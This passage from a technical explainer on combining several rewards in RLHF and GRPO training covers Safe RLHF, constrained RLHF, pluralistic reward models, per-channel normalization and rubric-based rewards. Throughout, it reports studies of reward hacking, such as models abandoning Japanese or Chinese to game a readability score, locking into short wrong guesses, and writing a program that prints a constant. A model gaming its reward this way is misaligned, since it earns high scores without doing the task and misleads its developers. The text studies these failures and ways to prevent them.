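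The policy then maximizes average reward while keeping average cost below a limit:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0.$$

The constant $d$ sets how strict the limit is. To enforce it, Dai and colleagues use a Lagrange multiplier, $\lambda$, which acts as the price of harm. Apart from the drift penalty, the policy trains on roughly

$$\frac{R - \lambda C}{1+\lambda}, \qquad \text{with} \qquad \ln \lambda_{\text{new}} = \ln \lambda + \alpha\,\lambda\,\big(\bar C + d\big),$$

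where $\bar C$ is a moving average of recent costs and $\alpha$ is a learning rate. With $\lambda = 1$, $\alpha = 0.01$ and $d = 0$, an average cost of 5 raises $\lambda$ to about 1.05, and an average cost of −5 lowers it to about 0.95.

Suppose a risky answer has a reward of 4 and a cost of 2, while a refusal has a reward of 0 and a cost of −3. At $\lambda = 1$, the refusal scores higher, 1.5 to 1. If the policy stays well within the limit and $\lambda$ falls to 0.2, the risky answer scores higher, 3 to 0.5. At any moment the policy is still training on something close to a weighted sum. The separate channels matter because the trainer can measure harm apart from helpfulness and change the weight in response.

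Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, and ran three rounds of labeling and training. From the second round on, they also attacked the latest model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers, and added these prompts to the training data. They tightened the limit on average cost from 0 to −3. Over the three rounds, the share of test answers that crowdworkers marked harmful fell from 53.08 to 2.45 percent. In human comparisons, the model's Elo rating rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. These gains combine the effects of the method, the new data and the repeated attacks.

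In one first-round comparison, workers relabeled the same answers with a single overall preference, and a policy was trained on those preferences with ordinary PPO. It became much more helpful but gained far less in harmlessness than the Safe RLHF policy. However, Safe RLHF also received a safe-or-unsafe label for every answer, so the two policies weren't trained on the same amount of information. Workers agreed with each other 61.65 percent of the time on overall preference, compared with 69 percent on helpfulness and 66.53 percent on safety when they judged these separately. This supports the idea that narrower questions produce more consistent labels.

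The other comparison replaced the moving multiplier with a fixed weight $\nu$ in $R - \nu C$, using seven values from 0.01 to 100. Extreme weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results, but GPT-4's judgments still favored Safe RLHF. Both methods kept the helpfulness and harmlessness labels separate, so the comparison is evidence for adjusting the weight during training but doesn't test separate labels against pooled ones.

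The constraint can also allow very harmful answers, because it limits only the average cost. Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less, but that was hard to train, so they limited the average instead. Nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 8 average −0.1, which satisfies a limit of zero even though one answer is very harmful. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two later methods that replace the limit on the average. HC-RLHF uses a high-confidence safety guarantee, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs.

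### Holding each channel where it is still useful

Constraints can also limit reward hacking. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) observe in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* that each channel in a combined reward stops tracking quality at a different point. A trainer who sees only the total can stop the whole run early, but can't tell which channel has gone too far.

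They trained GPT-2 to write the next line of everyday conversations. One channel measured how closely the wording matched a human reply, and the other checked whether the reply had the same purpose, such as asking a question. The gold score averaged several other measures of text quality and diversity. When they trained on one channel at a time, the gold score rose and then fell. They call the reward level at that peak the proxy point. They also fitted a surface to the results to estimate the best pair of levels, because the two channels affect each other.

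Two methods that kept the policy as close as possible to the original model did better than the obvious one, which maximizes the total while capping each channel at its proxy point. One of the two required each channel to reach at least its proxy point, and the other required each channel to stay at it. The second did slightly better by the end of training. Its multipliers can become negative, so training pushes a channel back down if it overshoots its proxy point.

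Both alternatives got higher gold scores than ordinary PPO, even though PPO had as many preliminary runs for tuning its weights. Setting the targets 10 percent higher or lower gave worse results. In training runs three times as long, the version that held each channel at its target was also more stable than PPO. This is good evidence that tracking channels separately can delay overoptimization, though only for a small model with two automatic rewards. Constraints have failed in some later tests with GRPO.

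The method also needs a gold score to find the proxy points, so that score is no longer an independent check. Any flaw in the gold score carries over to the proxy points. Moskovitz and colleagues reduced the computation needed to find the points with a version that searches for them during a single run, but it still has to query the gold score.

### Keeping track of raters and groups

Recording the standard behind each label doesn't help when raters apply the same standard differently, as when one finds an answer thorough and another finds it padded. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove that when a single reward serves several groups, the unavoidable loss for a group grows as its preferences become more distinctive and its share of the data shrinks.

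They demonstrated this with simulated raters, using GPT-4 to play two groups with conflicting tastes. A single reward model trained on the pooled choices had the following accuracy:

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Even at 2:1, the model predicted the minority's choices no better than a coin toss.

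MaxMin-RLHF needs to know which choices came from the same rater, but not which group the rater belongs to. It starts with one reward model per group and assigns each rater to the model that best predicts their choices. It then retrains each model on the raters assigned to it, and repeats the two steps until the groups settle. In the experiment, every rater was in the right group after four rounds. The policy then trains for whichever group is currently worst off:

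$$\max_\pi \; \min_u \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r_u(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $r_u$ is the reward model for group $u$.

Averaged over three pairs of groups, this policy beat the starting model in about 57 percent of comparisons by either group's standards. A policy trained on pooled 10:1 data won 55 percent by the majority's standards and 45 percent by the minority's. But the experiment formed its groups from equal numbers of raters, so pooled 1:1 data is the fairer comparison, and it gave 55 and 53 percent. That difference is small for a test with only 50 prompts.

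Finding the worst-off group also requires comparing scores between groups, but the Bradley-Terry model doesn't put those scores on a common scale. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, had a related problem when they trained one reward model for many users, because the learned rewards had very different scales. To address this, they scored each answer by the average probability that the user would prefer it to other answers. This score is in effect a Borda count for one person, and it always lies between 0 and 1.

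Variational preference learning infers a rater's preferences from several of their past choices. An encoder turns those choices into a probability distribution over a short vector, $z$, and the reward model scores new answers using $z$ as an extra input. Training favors accurate predictions of the rater's other choices and penalizes distributions of $z$ that stray far from a starting distribution shared by all raters. The method doesn't need the rater's name or demographic details.

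Poddar and colleagues created simulated users from UltraFeedback, each of whom judged answers by a single attribute, such as helpfulness or honesty. This table shows how accurately three kinds of reward model predicted their choices:

| Reward model | Two user types, Llama 2 7B | Four user types, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 47.2% | 53.5% |
| Distributional | 49.5% | 52.9% |
| Variational | 76.4% | 61.5% |

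The distributional model does no better than the pooled one here because knowing that people disagree doesn't tell it what a particular person wants. However, the experimenters removed the pairs on which all users agreed, which left the pooled model little to learn. The results show the method can tell these users apart, but its advantage would be smaller on ordinary data, where people often agree. The experimenters tested only reward models in the language experiments, but in simulated robot tasks they also trained policies that adapted to each user.

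*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) makes the choice of raters explicit. Its system for classifying content learns to predict how each rater in a dataset would label a new example. A developer then specifies a jury, for instance by setting how many seats go to people with particular characteristics. The system repeatedly draws jurors who fit the description, predicts their verdicts, and combines the results. The developer can change the jury without collecting new labels.

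### New raters and thin data

A method that keeps rater labels has limited use if it works only for the people who supplied them. MaxMin-RLHF and variational preference learning both infer a new rater's preferences from that person's choices, but the new raters in their experiments were of the same simulated types as the training raters. The results therefore don't show how either method handles a kind of preference absent from training.

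Several newer methods aim to need less data from each person. In low-rank reward modeling, or LoRe, which *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) explains, all raters share a small set of basic reward functions, $v_k$. Rater $n$ differs only in the weights:

$$R_n(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{nk}\, v_k(x,y).$$

If the shared functions are already in place and $K$ is 5, the trainer has to estimate only five weights for a new rater, which takes very few comparisons. As with successor features, the weights can't capture anything the shared functions leave out. *MiCRo* (2025) also mixes several reward functions, but sets the weights according to the prompt.

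Another way to handle thin data is partial pooling, which pulls each rater's estimate toward the group average, more strongly when the rater has supplied few labels. *PEBS* (2026) applies this to differences in how raters use the scoring scale, and notes that a fully pooled model fits an average rater who may not match any actual person. At the other extreme, *TIGER* (2026) trains a separate 27-billion-parameter reward model for each of five raters of research ideas. That may be practical for five people with many ratings each, but not for a million users.

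Evidence on new prompts is somewhat encouraging. *PersRM-R1* (2025) reports that a reward model trained on limited personal data also performed strongly on genres of writing it hadn't seen, which suggests that it had learned more than the topics in its training data. But *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) found that reward models trained to judge personalized answers had a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings. Those models were small and predicted people's ratings in general, so models that learn each user's preferences could still do better. Even trained human raters agreed only moderately. The study suggests that the best judge of a personalized answer is the person it was written for, but it is hard to have that person rate every training example.

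Keeping rater labels has other drawbacks. *MPO* (2025) points out that training several reward models takes more compute, and that balancing competing objectives can make reinforcement learning unstable. Labels also create a privacy risk, since even an anonymous rater number links all of a person's choices, which may cover health or politics. Leaving out demographic details doesn't remove the risk, because the inferred vector is meant to describe what the person prefers. In Poddar and colleagues' experiment, the vectors for the two types of user formed visibly separate clusters.

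Someone also has to decide how much each judgment counts. In Safe RLHF, the developers choose the categories of harm and the limit on the average harmfulness score. In jury learning, they choose the jurors. MaxMin-RLHF gives priority to the worst-off group regardless of its size, so a small group that is hard to please can dominate training. Pooling also weights the judgments, since each group has influence in proportion to the number of comparisons it happened to supply.

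## Adding correctness, format and length rewards together in GRPO

When a developer adds several rewards together, their effective weights in training may differ from the ones the developer chose. Developers of reasoning models often reward a correct final answer, the required format and an acceptable length, all of which are easy to check. Training on the sum of these rewards can make a model less accurate. Most experiments on this problem use GRPO, which compares each sampled answer with the others for the same prompt.

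### What a total hides

Suppose the correctness, format and length checks each give a score of 0 or 1, and the scores are weighted equally. An answer that passes only the correctness check, [1, 0, 0], then gets the same total as one that passes only the format check, [0, 1, 0], just as answers A and B tied in the earlier coding example. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) calls this profile aliasing.

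GRPO's division by the standard deviation also erases scale. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, give an example with two answers and two checks. Totals of 0 and 1 produce advantages of −0.71 and +0.71, and so do totals of 0 and 2, although the better answer then passes both checks instead of one. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of answers.)

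Their method, GDPO, normalizes each channel within the group before adding the results:

$$A_i = \sum_k \frac{r_{ik} - \mathrm{mean}(r_{1k},\dots,r_{Gk})}{\mathrm{std}(r_{1k},\dots,r_{Gk})}.$$

If the answers tie on a channel, that channel contributes nothing to the advantages. When the two answers have totals of 0 and 1, only one channel separates them, and the advantages are still ±0.71. When the totals are 0 and 2, both channels separate them, and the advantages double to ±1.41. *BalCapRL* (2026), a study of image captioning, makes the general point that equal totals no longer have to produce equal advantages after this change.

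Under GDPO, answers that pass different checks can still end up with the same advantage. In the coding example, two of the four answers pass the tests and two pass the length check. The long but working answer A gets +1 for tests and −1 for length, and the short but broken answer B gets the reverse, so both total zero again. The advantages are also zero for three answers that each pass exactly one of two checks, although Liu and colleagues expect GDPO to make them nonzero. Each answer that passes one check fails the other, so its two normalized scores are exact opposites and cancel.

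GDPO then normalizes the summed advantages across the whole batch, which keeps updates about the same size however many channels there are. Without this step, some training runs failed to converge.

### What normalizing each channel achieves

Liu and colleagues first compared GDPO and GRPO on tool calling, in which a model has to choose the right functions and arguments and write them in a set format. Over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, GDPO averaged 32.8 percent accuracy and 80.7 percent correct formatting, compared with 30.2 percent and 76.3 percent for GRPO. Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation also distinguishes the two pairs of totals, but models trained that way never learned the format.

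They then trained models on math problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. These are the accuracies on AIME, a difficult school math contest:

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |

GDPO did better than GRPO, but all three models became less accurate on AIME than before training. Their answers became much shorter. Before training, 71 to 92 percent of answers exceeded the length limit, and after GDPO at most 6.5 percent did. Accuracy improved on several easier benchmarks. In the training curves for the smallest model, both methods brought the length reward to its maximum within about 100 steps while correctness dropped, and GDPO then recovered more of the lost correctness than GRPO did.

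Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, had already proposed the same per-channel step, without the batch normalization. Their argument concerns scale. If the channels are uncorrelated and the group is large, the correlation between channel $k$ and GRPO's advantage is

$$\mathrm{Corr}(r_k, A) = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the channel's standard deviation and $\sigma$ is that of the total. With standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total's is about 5.1, so the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. Training then follows the second channel almost exclusively, whatever it measures. Under MO-GRPO, each of $K$ uncorrelated channels has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{K}$, here 0.71. Changing a channel's scale from 0–1 to 0–100 no longer makes any difference.

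They tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward was BLEURT, a learned measure of translation accuracy, and the other was an automatic readability score. GPT-4o-mini, which was not used in training, compared the trained model's translations with the untrained model's.

| Training | Translation accuracy | Readability | Preferred to untrained |
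|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

GRPO raised the readability score by teaching the model to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually to stop writing Japanese. In one example, an English sentence scored 0.99 for readability. The same thing happened in translation into Chinese, where 68.7 percent of the GRPO model's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 5.6 percent for MO-GRPO and 14.7 percent before training.

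The readability scores in these experiments were flawed because they rewarded text in the wrong language. When Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for text that wasn't Chinese, GRPO's rate of such outputs fell to 1.2 percent. GPT-4o-mini preferred its translations in 71.5 percent of cases, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0 percent, so correcting the readability reward removed most of the difference between the methods. Scaling each reward by a fixed amount, estimated in advance from other data, also prevented the reward hacking. MO-GRPO's benefit seems to come from balancing the rewards sensibly, and normalizing within each group is a convenient way to do that without tuning.

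Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that developers don't always want an even balance between rewards. Safety may matter more than style, or one reward model may be more reliable than another. They also tested MO-GRPO with a reward model that favors long answers and a reward for matching a reference length. It kept both scores close to their starting values, sacrificing neither but barely improving them.

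### A total that rises while accuracy falls

This kind of failure can happen even when each reward is valid. Yuan and colleagues trained models on 10,000 math problems with three such rewards. The accuracy reward checked the final answer, and the format reward required a block of reasoning followed by an answer block. The length reward was 1 for answers of up to 2,800 tokens and fell to 0 at 3,000, where generation stopped.

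In a diagnostic run with equal weights, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 between steps 35 and 40, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The format and length rewards together must have risen from about 1.19 to 1.88 out of a possible 2. The model had learned to give short, correctly formatted wrong answers, which earn the reward vector [0, 1, 1].

The length reward did not require answers that short, but an attempt that hits the 3,000-token limit can lose all three rewards. Suppose a serious attempt at a hard problem earns 3 with probability $p$ and otherwise hits the limit and earns 0. A quick guess in the right format reliably earns 2, so guessing has the higher expected reward when $p$ is below two-thirds.

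Guessing is hard to reverse once it spreads, which Yuan and colleagues call shortcut lock-in. GRPO learns from the accuracy reward only when a group contains both right and wrong answers. If all problems were equally hard, 9 percent of eight-answer groups would have no correct answer at an accuracy of 0.258, and 47 percent would have none at an accuracy of 0.090.

Their remedy, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), changes the weights during training. For each channel, it tracks the recent average score $\mu_i$, the standard deviation $\sigma_i$ and the latest change in the average, $\Delta_i$. It then computes three signals:

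$$S_i = \mathrm{softplus}\big(k_s(\bar\mu - \mu_i)\big), \quad V_i = 1 + \lambda\,\frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i + \epsilon}, \quad P_i = \mathrm{softplus}(-k_p \Delta_i).$$

Here $\mathrm{softplus}(z) = \ln(1+e^z)$, which is always positive and rises with $z$. The term $\bar\mu$ is the average of the channels' averages, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. $S_i$ is high for a channel that lags behind the others, $V_i$ is high for one whose scores vary a lot relative to their average, and $P_i$ is high for one that has stalled or is getting worse. Each channel's weight is proportional to the product $S_iV_iP_i$, and the weights average 1.

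Suppose accuracy averages 0.3, format and length each average 0.9, and none of them is changing. With the default settings for math ($k_s = k_p = 5$, $\lambda = 1$) and pass-or-fail scores, the weights are about 2.6 for accuracy and 0.2 for each of the others. A wrong answer that passes the format and length checks now earns 0.4, while a correct answer that fails both earns 2.6. The trainer could not compute these weights from the total reward, because the total doesn't show which of the three has the low average.

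Yuan and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on three sets of math problems and averaged the scores:

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| GRPO, equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| GRPO, double weight on accuracy | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 |
| GRPO, AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |
| GDPO, equal weights | 52.5 | 86.2 | 85.8 |
| GDPO, AMRP | 57.2 | 66.4 | 65.8 |

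GRPO with equal weights lowered the model's accuracy by 18 points. AMRP improved accuracy by about 5 points over the untrained model, but its format and length scores were each about 25 points lower than with equal weights. On AIME, AMRP raised accuracy from 26.0 to 32.0, but only 42.7 percent of its answers had the right format. Hard problems take more reasoning, so more answers reached the limit before the model closed its answer block.

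AMRP's advantage over equal weights is large, but its gain over the untrained model is less certain. The main results come from single runs, and 60.7 is the best average among the settings Yuan and colleagues tried for AMRP's parameters. The other settings averaged between 54.5 and 59.1, and two of them were below the untrained model's 55.9. Yuan and colleagues also didn't train a model on the accuracy reward alone, so it's unclear whether the format and length rewards improved accuracy.

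The damage from equal weights also depends on the model and the rewards. DeepSeek-Math-7B started with an accuracy of 8.5 and improved to 15.9 with equal weights and to 18.6 with AMRP. When the rewards were ArmoRM's scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which tend to rise together, Qwen3-4B averaged 78.9 with equal weights and 79.5 with AMRP.

### Why the easier reward wins

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues study a mathematical model with two pass-or-fail rewards, a main one such as correctness and an auxiliary one such as brevity. For each prompt, the policy can aim for brevity, aim for correctness, or do neither and earn nothing. The outcomes have these probabilities:

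| Policy's choice | Correct and short | Correct only | Short only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim for brevity | $\eta$ | 0 | $1-\eta$ | 0 |
| Aim for correctness | $\eta$ | $(1-\eta)\rho$ | 0 | $(1-\eta)(1-\rho)$ |

The compatibility $\eta$ is the chance that one answer satisfies both rewards. The success rate $\rho$, which is less than 1, is the chance that an attempt at correctness works in the remaining cases. An attempt at brevity always produces a short answer.

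An aggregation rule $f$ turns the two results into one reward, with correctness listed first. The rule is symmetric if it pays the same for correctness alone as for brevity alone, so $f(1,0) = f(0,1)$. Aiming for brevity then has the higher expected reward, by

$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\,\big(f(1,0)-f(0,0)\big).$$

Take $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$, and let $f$ be the sum of the two rewards. Aiming for correctness gives a correct answer 91 percent of the time and earns 1.01 on average. Aiming for brevity gives a correct answer 10 percent of the time but earns 1.10. The gap is $0.9 \times 0.1 \times 1 = 0.09$. If the developer values correctness at 0.9 and brevity at 0.1, aiming for correctness is worth 0.83, while aiming for brevity, which training favors, is worth 0.19.

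Li and colleagues prove that under GRPO's expected updates, the policy converges to always aiming for brevity, whatever its starting probabilities. The theorem requires $\eta$ and $\rho$ to be below 1 and covers every symmetric rule that scores an answer higher for satisfying one reward than none, and never lower for satisfying more. In one calculation, the policy initially aimed for correctness 45 percent of the time and brevity 5 percent. The share aimed at correctness rose at first, because aiming for correctness scored higher than aiming for neither, but after about 10,000 updates the policy aimed for brevity 99 percent of the time.

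Exact policy-gradient training ends the same way, because the summed reward is higher for the behavior the developer doesn't want. The basic problem therefore isn't specific to GRPO, but GRPO complicates the obvious fix of giving brevity a smaller weight.

Suppose none of eight answers to a hard problem is correct, and two of them are short. With a brevity weight of 0.1, the short answers get a reward of 0.1 and the rest get 0. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the short answers get an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58. With a weight of 0.001, the advantages are the same. So on problems the model can't yet solve, lowering the brevity weight doesn't weaken the push toward short answers. Liu and colleagues saw something similar in practice. Cutting the weight of their length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how often answers ran over the limit, and only a weight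 of 0.25 clearly relaxed the constraint.

### Paying for brevity only when the answer is correct

A developer can avoid the problem by making the easy reward conditional on the hard one. When Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only for correct answers, the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy with GDPO rose from 53.1 to 57.7 percent, compared with 55.4 percent for the untrained model. The share of answers over the length limit also rose, from 0.2 to 12.3 percent. With ordinary GRPO, the same change improved accuracy less, from 50.2 to 53.3 percent.

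Li and colleagues developed this into trust-anchored gating (TAG). One channel serves as the anchor, and the others count only if an answer satisfies it. With correctness $R_P$ as the anchor and one auxiliary reward $R_A$, the training reward is

$$R_{\mathrm{TAG}} = R_P\,\frac{1+\lambda R_A}{1+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, a wrong answer earns 0 whatever its length, a correct long answer earns 0.5, and a correct short one earns 1. In the numerical example above, aiming for brevity now earns 0.10 on average and aiming for correctness earns about 0.51. If no answer in a group is correct, every reward is zero and the group has no effect. Li and colleagues prove that with this reward and any positive $\lambda$, GRPO's expected updates lead to correctness from any starting point, as long as $\rho$ is above 0 and $\eta$ is below 1.

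To choose the anchor, they train a separate copy of the model on each channel alone for 300 steps, then measure how far each copy has drifted from the original:

$$\text{drift}_k = \text{average over tokens written by copy } k \text{ of } \log\frac{\pi_k(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

The channel with the least drift becomes the anchor. The original model almost never takes a shortcut such as answering every problem with a bare guess, so the shortcut's probability under $\pi_0$ is tiny and the ratio is large. For Qwen3-4B, training on brevity alone gave a drift of 4.18 per token, against 1.01 for correctness. Measuring the difference on text written by the original model would have reversed the order, with 0.15 for brevity and 0.68 for correctness, because that text hardly ever contains the shortcut.

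This procedure selected correctness as the anchor in every experiment, but the researchers already knew that correctness was the main goal. The procedure is less convincing as a general test of which reward to trust, because a trivial check that the model already passes would cause almost no drift and so would become the anchor.

The main experiment trained Qwen3-4B on hard math problems, with an auxiliary reward for answers shorter than 200 tokens. Pass@4 is the share of problems on which at least one of four answers is correct.

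| Training reward | Pass@4 | Average tokens | Correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.076 | 497 | 0.3% |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 11.8% |
| Equal sum | 0.220 | 9 | 20.7% |
| 0.9 correctness, 0.1 brevity | 0.213 | 9 | 20.0% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.217 | 9 | 20.2% |
| Constraint on brevity | 0.222 | 9 | 20.6% |
| TAG | 0.581 | 175 | 33.2% |

All four ungated combinations taught the model to write a nine-token guess. (The untrained model did even worse, probably because many of its attempts didn't finish within the 512-token limit.) Training on correctness alone scored about 0.41 higher than any of the four. One clean scalar can therefore be much better than several sound rewards combined badly. TAG scored about 5 points lower on pass@4 than correctness alone, but its answers were 44 percent shorter.

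TAG still gives the policy a single number. Channel labels help here because they let the trainer treat correctness and brevity unequally.

The constraint gives the best evidence for lock-in. It required at least half of the answers to be short and added a reward for brevity that grew until the model complied. That reward then fell to zero within about twenty steps and training continued on correctness alone, but the model kept guessing. This isn't a full test of Moskovitz and colleagues' constrained method, which holds every channel at a level chosen with a gold score.

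Putting conditions on the reward doesn't always work either. Li and colleagues also tried rewarding only answers that were both correct and short, which gave a pass@4 of 0.219. Under that rule, a correct long solution earns nothing, so a lucky guess is the easiest way to get any reward. TAG avoids this by still rewarding correct answers that are long.

In a harsher test, the auxiliary reward favored negative final answers, although only about 5 percent of the problems had one. Adding the rewards with equal weight led Qwen3-4B to answer with a negative number every time and cut its pass@4 to 0.041, while TAG kept it at 0.632. A fixed weighting of 0.9 to 0.1 worked for this model, which scored 0.616, but failed for the 1.7-billion-parameter version, which scored 0.040. Weights tuned on one model could therefore fail on another.

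The pattern also held for programming. With a reward for fast programs, training on the equal sum lowered Qwen3-4B's pass@4 from 0.459 to 0.350. TAG scored 0.595, about the same as training on correctness alone, and its programs ran somewhat faster. A smaller model trained on the sum wrote one program that printed a constant without reading its input.

Training for brevity still lowers accuracy when the rewards are gated. On two Llama models with a 128-token target, TAG's accuracy was 0.657 and 0.627, compared with 0.766 for both models with correctness alone. The equal sum was less harmful on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with a 512-token target, where its accuracy was 0.579, compared with 0.663 for TAG and 0.708 for correctness alone. With the negative-answer reward, however, the sum reduced this larger model's accuracy to 0.044.

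### When normalizing the channels is enough

The two studies' results on per-channel normalization seem to conflict. Yuan and colleagues raised average accuracy from 37.5 to 52.5 by replacing GRPO with GDPO while keeping the same fixed weights, whereas Li and colleagues found that MO-GRPO did no better than an ordinary sum. The results conflict less than they seem to, because GDPO's 52.5 is still below the untrained model's 55.9, so normalization did not fully protect accuracy in either study.

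The rest may depend on how often correct answers are also short. Normalizing a channel increases the advantage of passing a check that few other answers in the group pass. The next table applies MO-GRPO, with the ordinary standard deviation, to two invented groups of eight answers.

| Type of answer | Number in group 1 | Advantage | Number in group 2 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and long | 6 | +0.20 | 4 | −0.20 |
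| Correct and short | 0 | none | 2 | +1.87 |
| Wrong and short | 1 | +0.91 | 1 | −0.44 |
| Wrong and long | 1 | −2.11 | 1 | −2.51 |

In group 1, the only short answer is wrong, but it gets a larger advantage than any of the six correct ones. Ordinary GRPO would give all seven the same advantage, so normalization strengthens the incentive to give a short wrong answer. In group 2, two of the correct answers are also short, so brevity is no longer rare and training discourages the short wrong answer.

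Li and colleagues found this kind of threshold in their mathematical model. Their theorem about symmetric rules doesn't cover MO-GRPO, so they calculated its expected updates numerically. With $\rho = 0.9$ and eight answers per group, MO-GRPO moves the policy toward brevity when the compatibility $\eta$ is below 0.18. At $\eta = 0.1$, this takes about 7,200 updates, compared with 10,200 for ordinary GRPO. Above the threshold, the policy can keep favoring correctness, but only if it starts close enough to doing so. When $\rho$ was 0.75 or lower, a policy that favored correctness was unstable at every compatibility they tried, up to 0.6.

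The length targets in the two studies fit this explanation. Li and colleagues rewarded answers under 200 tokens, although the model averaged 310 after training on correctness alone. Yuan and colleagues penalized only answers longer than 2,800 tokens, a limit that many correct solutions would meet even without a penalty. This is probably the main reason the results differ, but GDPO's extra batch normalization and the different training data could also have contributed.

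Normalization also weakens the main reward as the number of channels grows. With five uncorrelated channels, each one, including correctness, has a correlation of only 0.45 with the advantage. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practitioners' training logs, describes four attempts at GDPO-style training, none of which beat a baseline that gated the extra rewards. The first used five channels, and the practitioners attribute its failure to a diluted correctness signal. This is weak evidence, since one of the other runs ended when it ran out of memory, but it agrees with the controlled experiments.

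Almost all of these results come from models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and two or three rewards, on tasks where a program can check the answer. Gating depends on the accuracy of its anchor. If the anchor were a learned reward model, an answer that it wrongly scored highly would receive the auxiliary rewards too. TAG also assumes that one aim clearly comes first. This is reasonable for correctness and brevity, but harder to defend for helpfulness and harmlessness, where a developer may not want either one to count only after the other.

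## Rubrics that grade many criteria and return one number

Many questions have no answer that a program can check. For a question like a request for medical advice, developers can write a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a good answer to that particular question, usually weighted by importance. A judge model decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the trainer combines the verdicts into a reward. If criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$, and $g_k$ is 1 when the judge accepts it and 0 otherwise, the usual reward is the normalized weighted sum

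$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k},$$

which always lies between 0 and 1.

The next table shows grades for two invented answers to a parent who writes, "My baby has a fever." The weights follow *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which gives essential criteria a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a pitfall 0.8.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
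|---|---|---|---|
| Says that a baby under three months needs urgent medical care | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Explains how to take the baby's temperature | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Recommends regular feeds | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Does not recommend aspirin | 0.8 | Yes | Yes |
| Reward | | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Each answer earns 1.8 of the 2.8 available points. The judge has recorded that B leaves out the most important advice, but GRPO receives two equal rewards, so training does not favor A. If the rubric had one more optional criterion and only B met it, B would score higher than A.

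### Scoring criteria one by one or all together

Gunjal and colleagues call this weighted sum explicit aggregation. They compared it with implicit aggregation, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Either o3-mini or GPT-4o wrote the rubrics in advance from a reference answer to each question. They tested the medical models on a 1,000-question version of HealthBench and the science models on GPQA-Diamond.

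| Training reward | HealthBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rating, no rubric | 24.9 | 34.1 |
| Overall rating, reference answer shown | 31.6 | 37.8 |
| o3-mini rubric, separate verdicts | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| o3-mini rubric, one rating | 31.1 | 38.6 |
| GPT-4o rubric, separate verdicts | 29.8 | 30.3 |
| GPT-4o rubric, one rating | 31.9 | 36.6 |

One rating for the whole rubric did better than separate verdicts in all four comparisons, by about 2 to 6 points. The GPQA results are noisy, with standard deviations of 2 to 5 points across repeated evaluations.

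Showing the judge a rubric clearly helped, raising the HealthBench score from 24.9 to more than 31. But scoring the criteria separately and adding them up lost some of that gain, and nearly all of it with the o3-mini rubrics, which weighs against the idea that separate judgments make a better reward. The rubric seems to help by telling the judge what to look for. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of separate scoring, because the explicit version also used fixed weights and yes-or-no verdicts, while a judge giving one rating can decide how much each criterion matters for a given answer.

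Rubrics can also make up for a weak judge. When Gunjal and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge, showing it the rubric raised the trained policy's score from 22.0 to 26.7. With a 14-billion-parameter judge, the rubric raised the score only from 24.9 to 25.0.

### Errors by the judge

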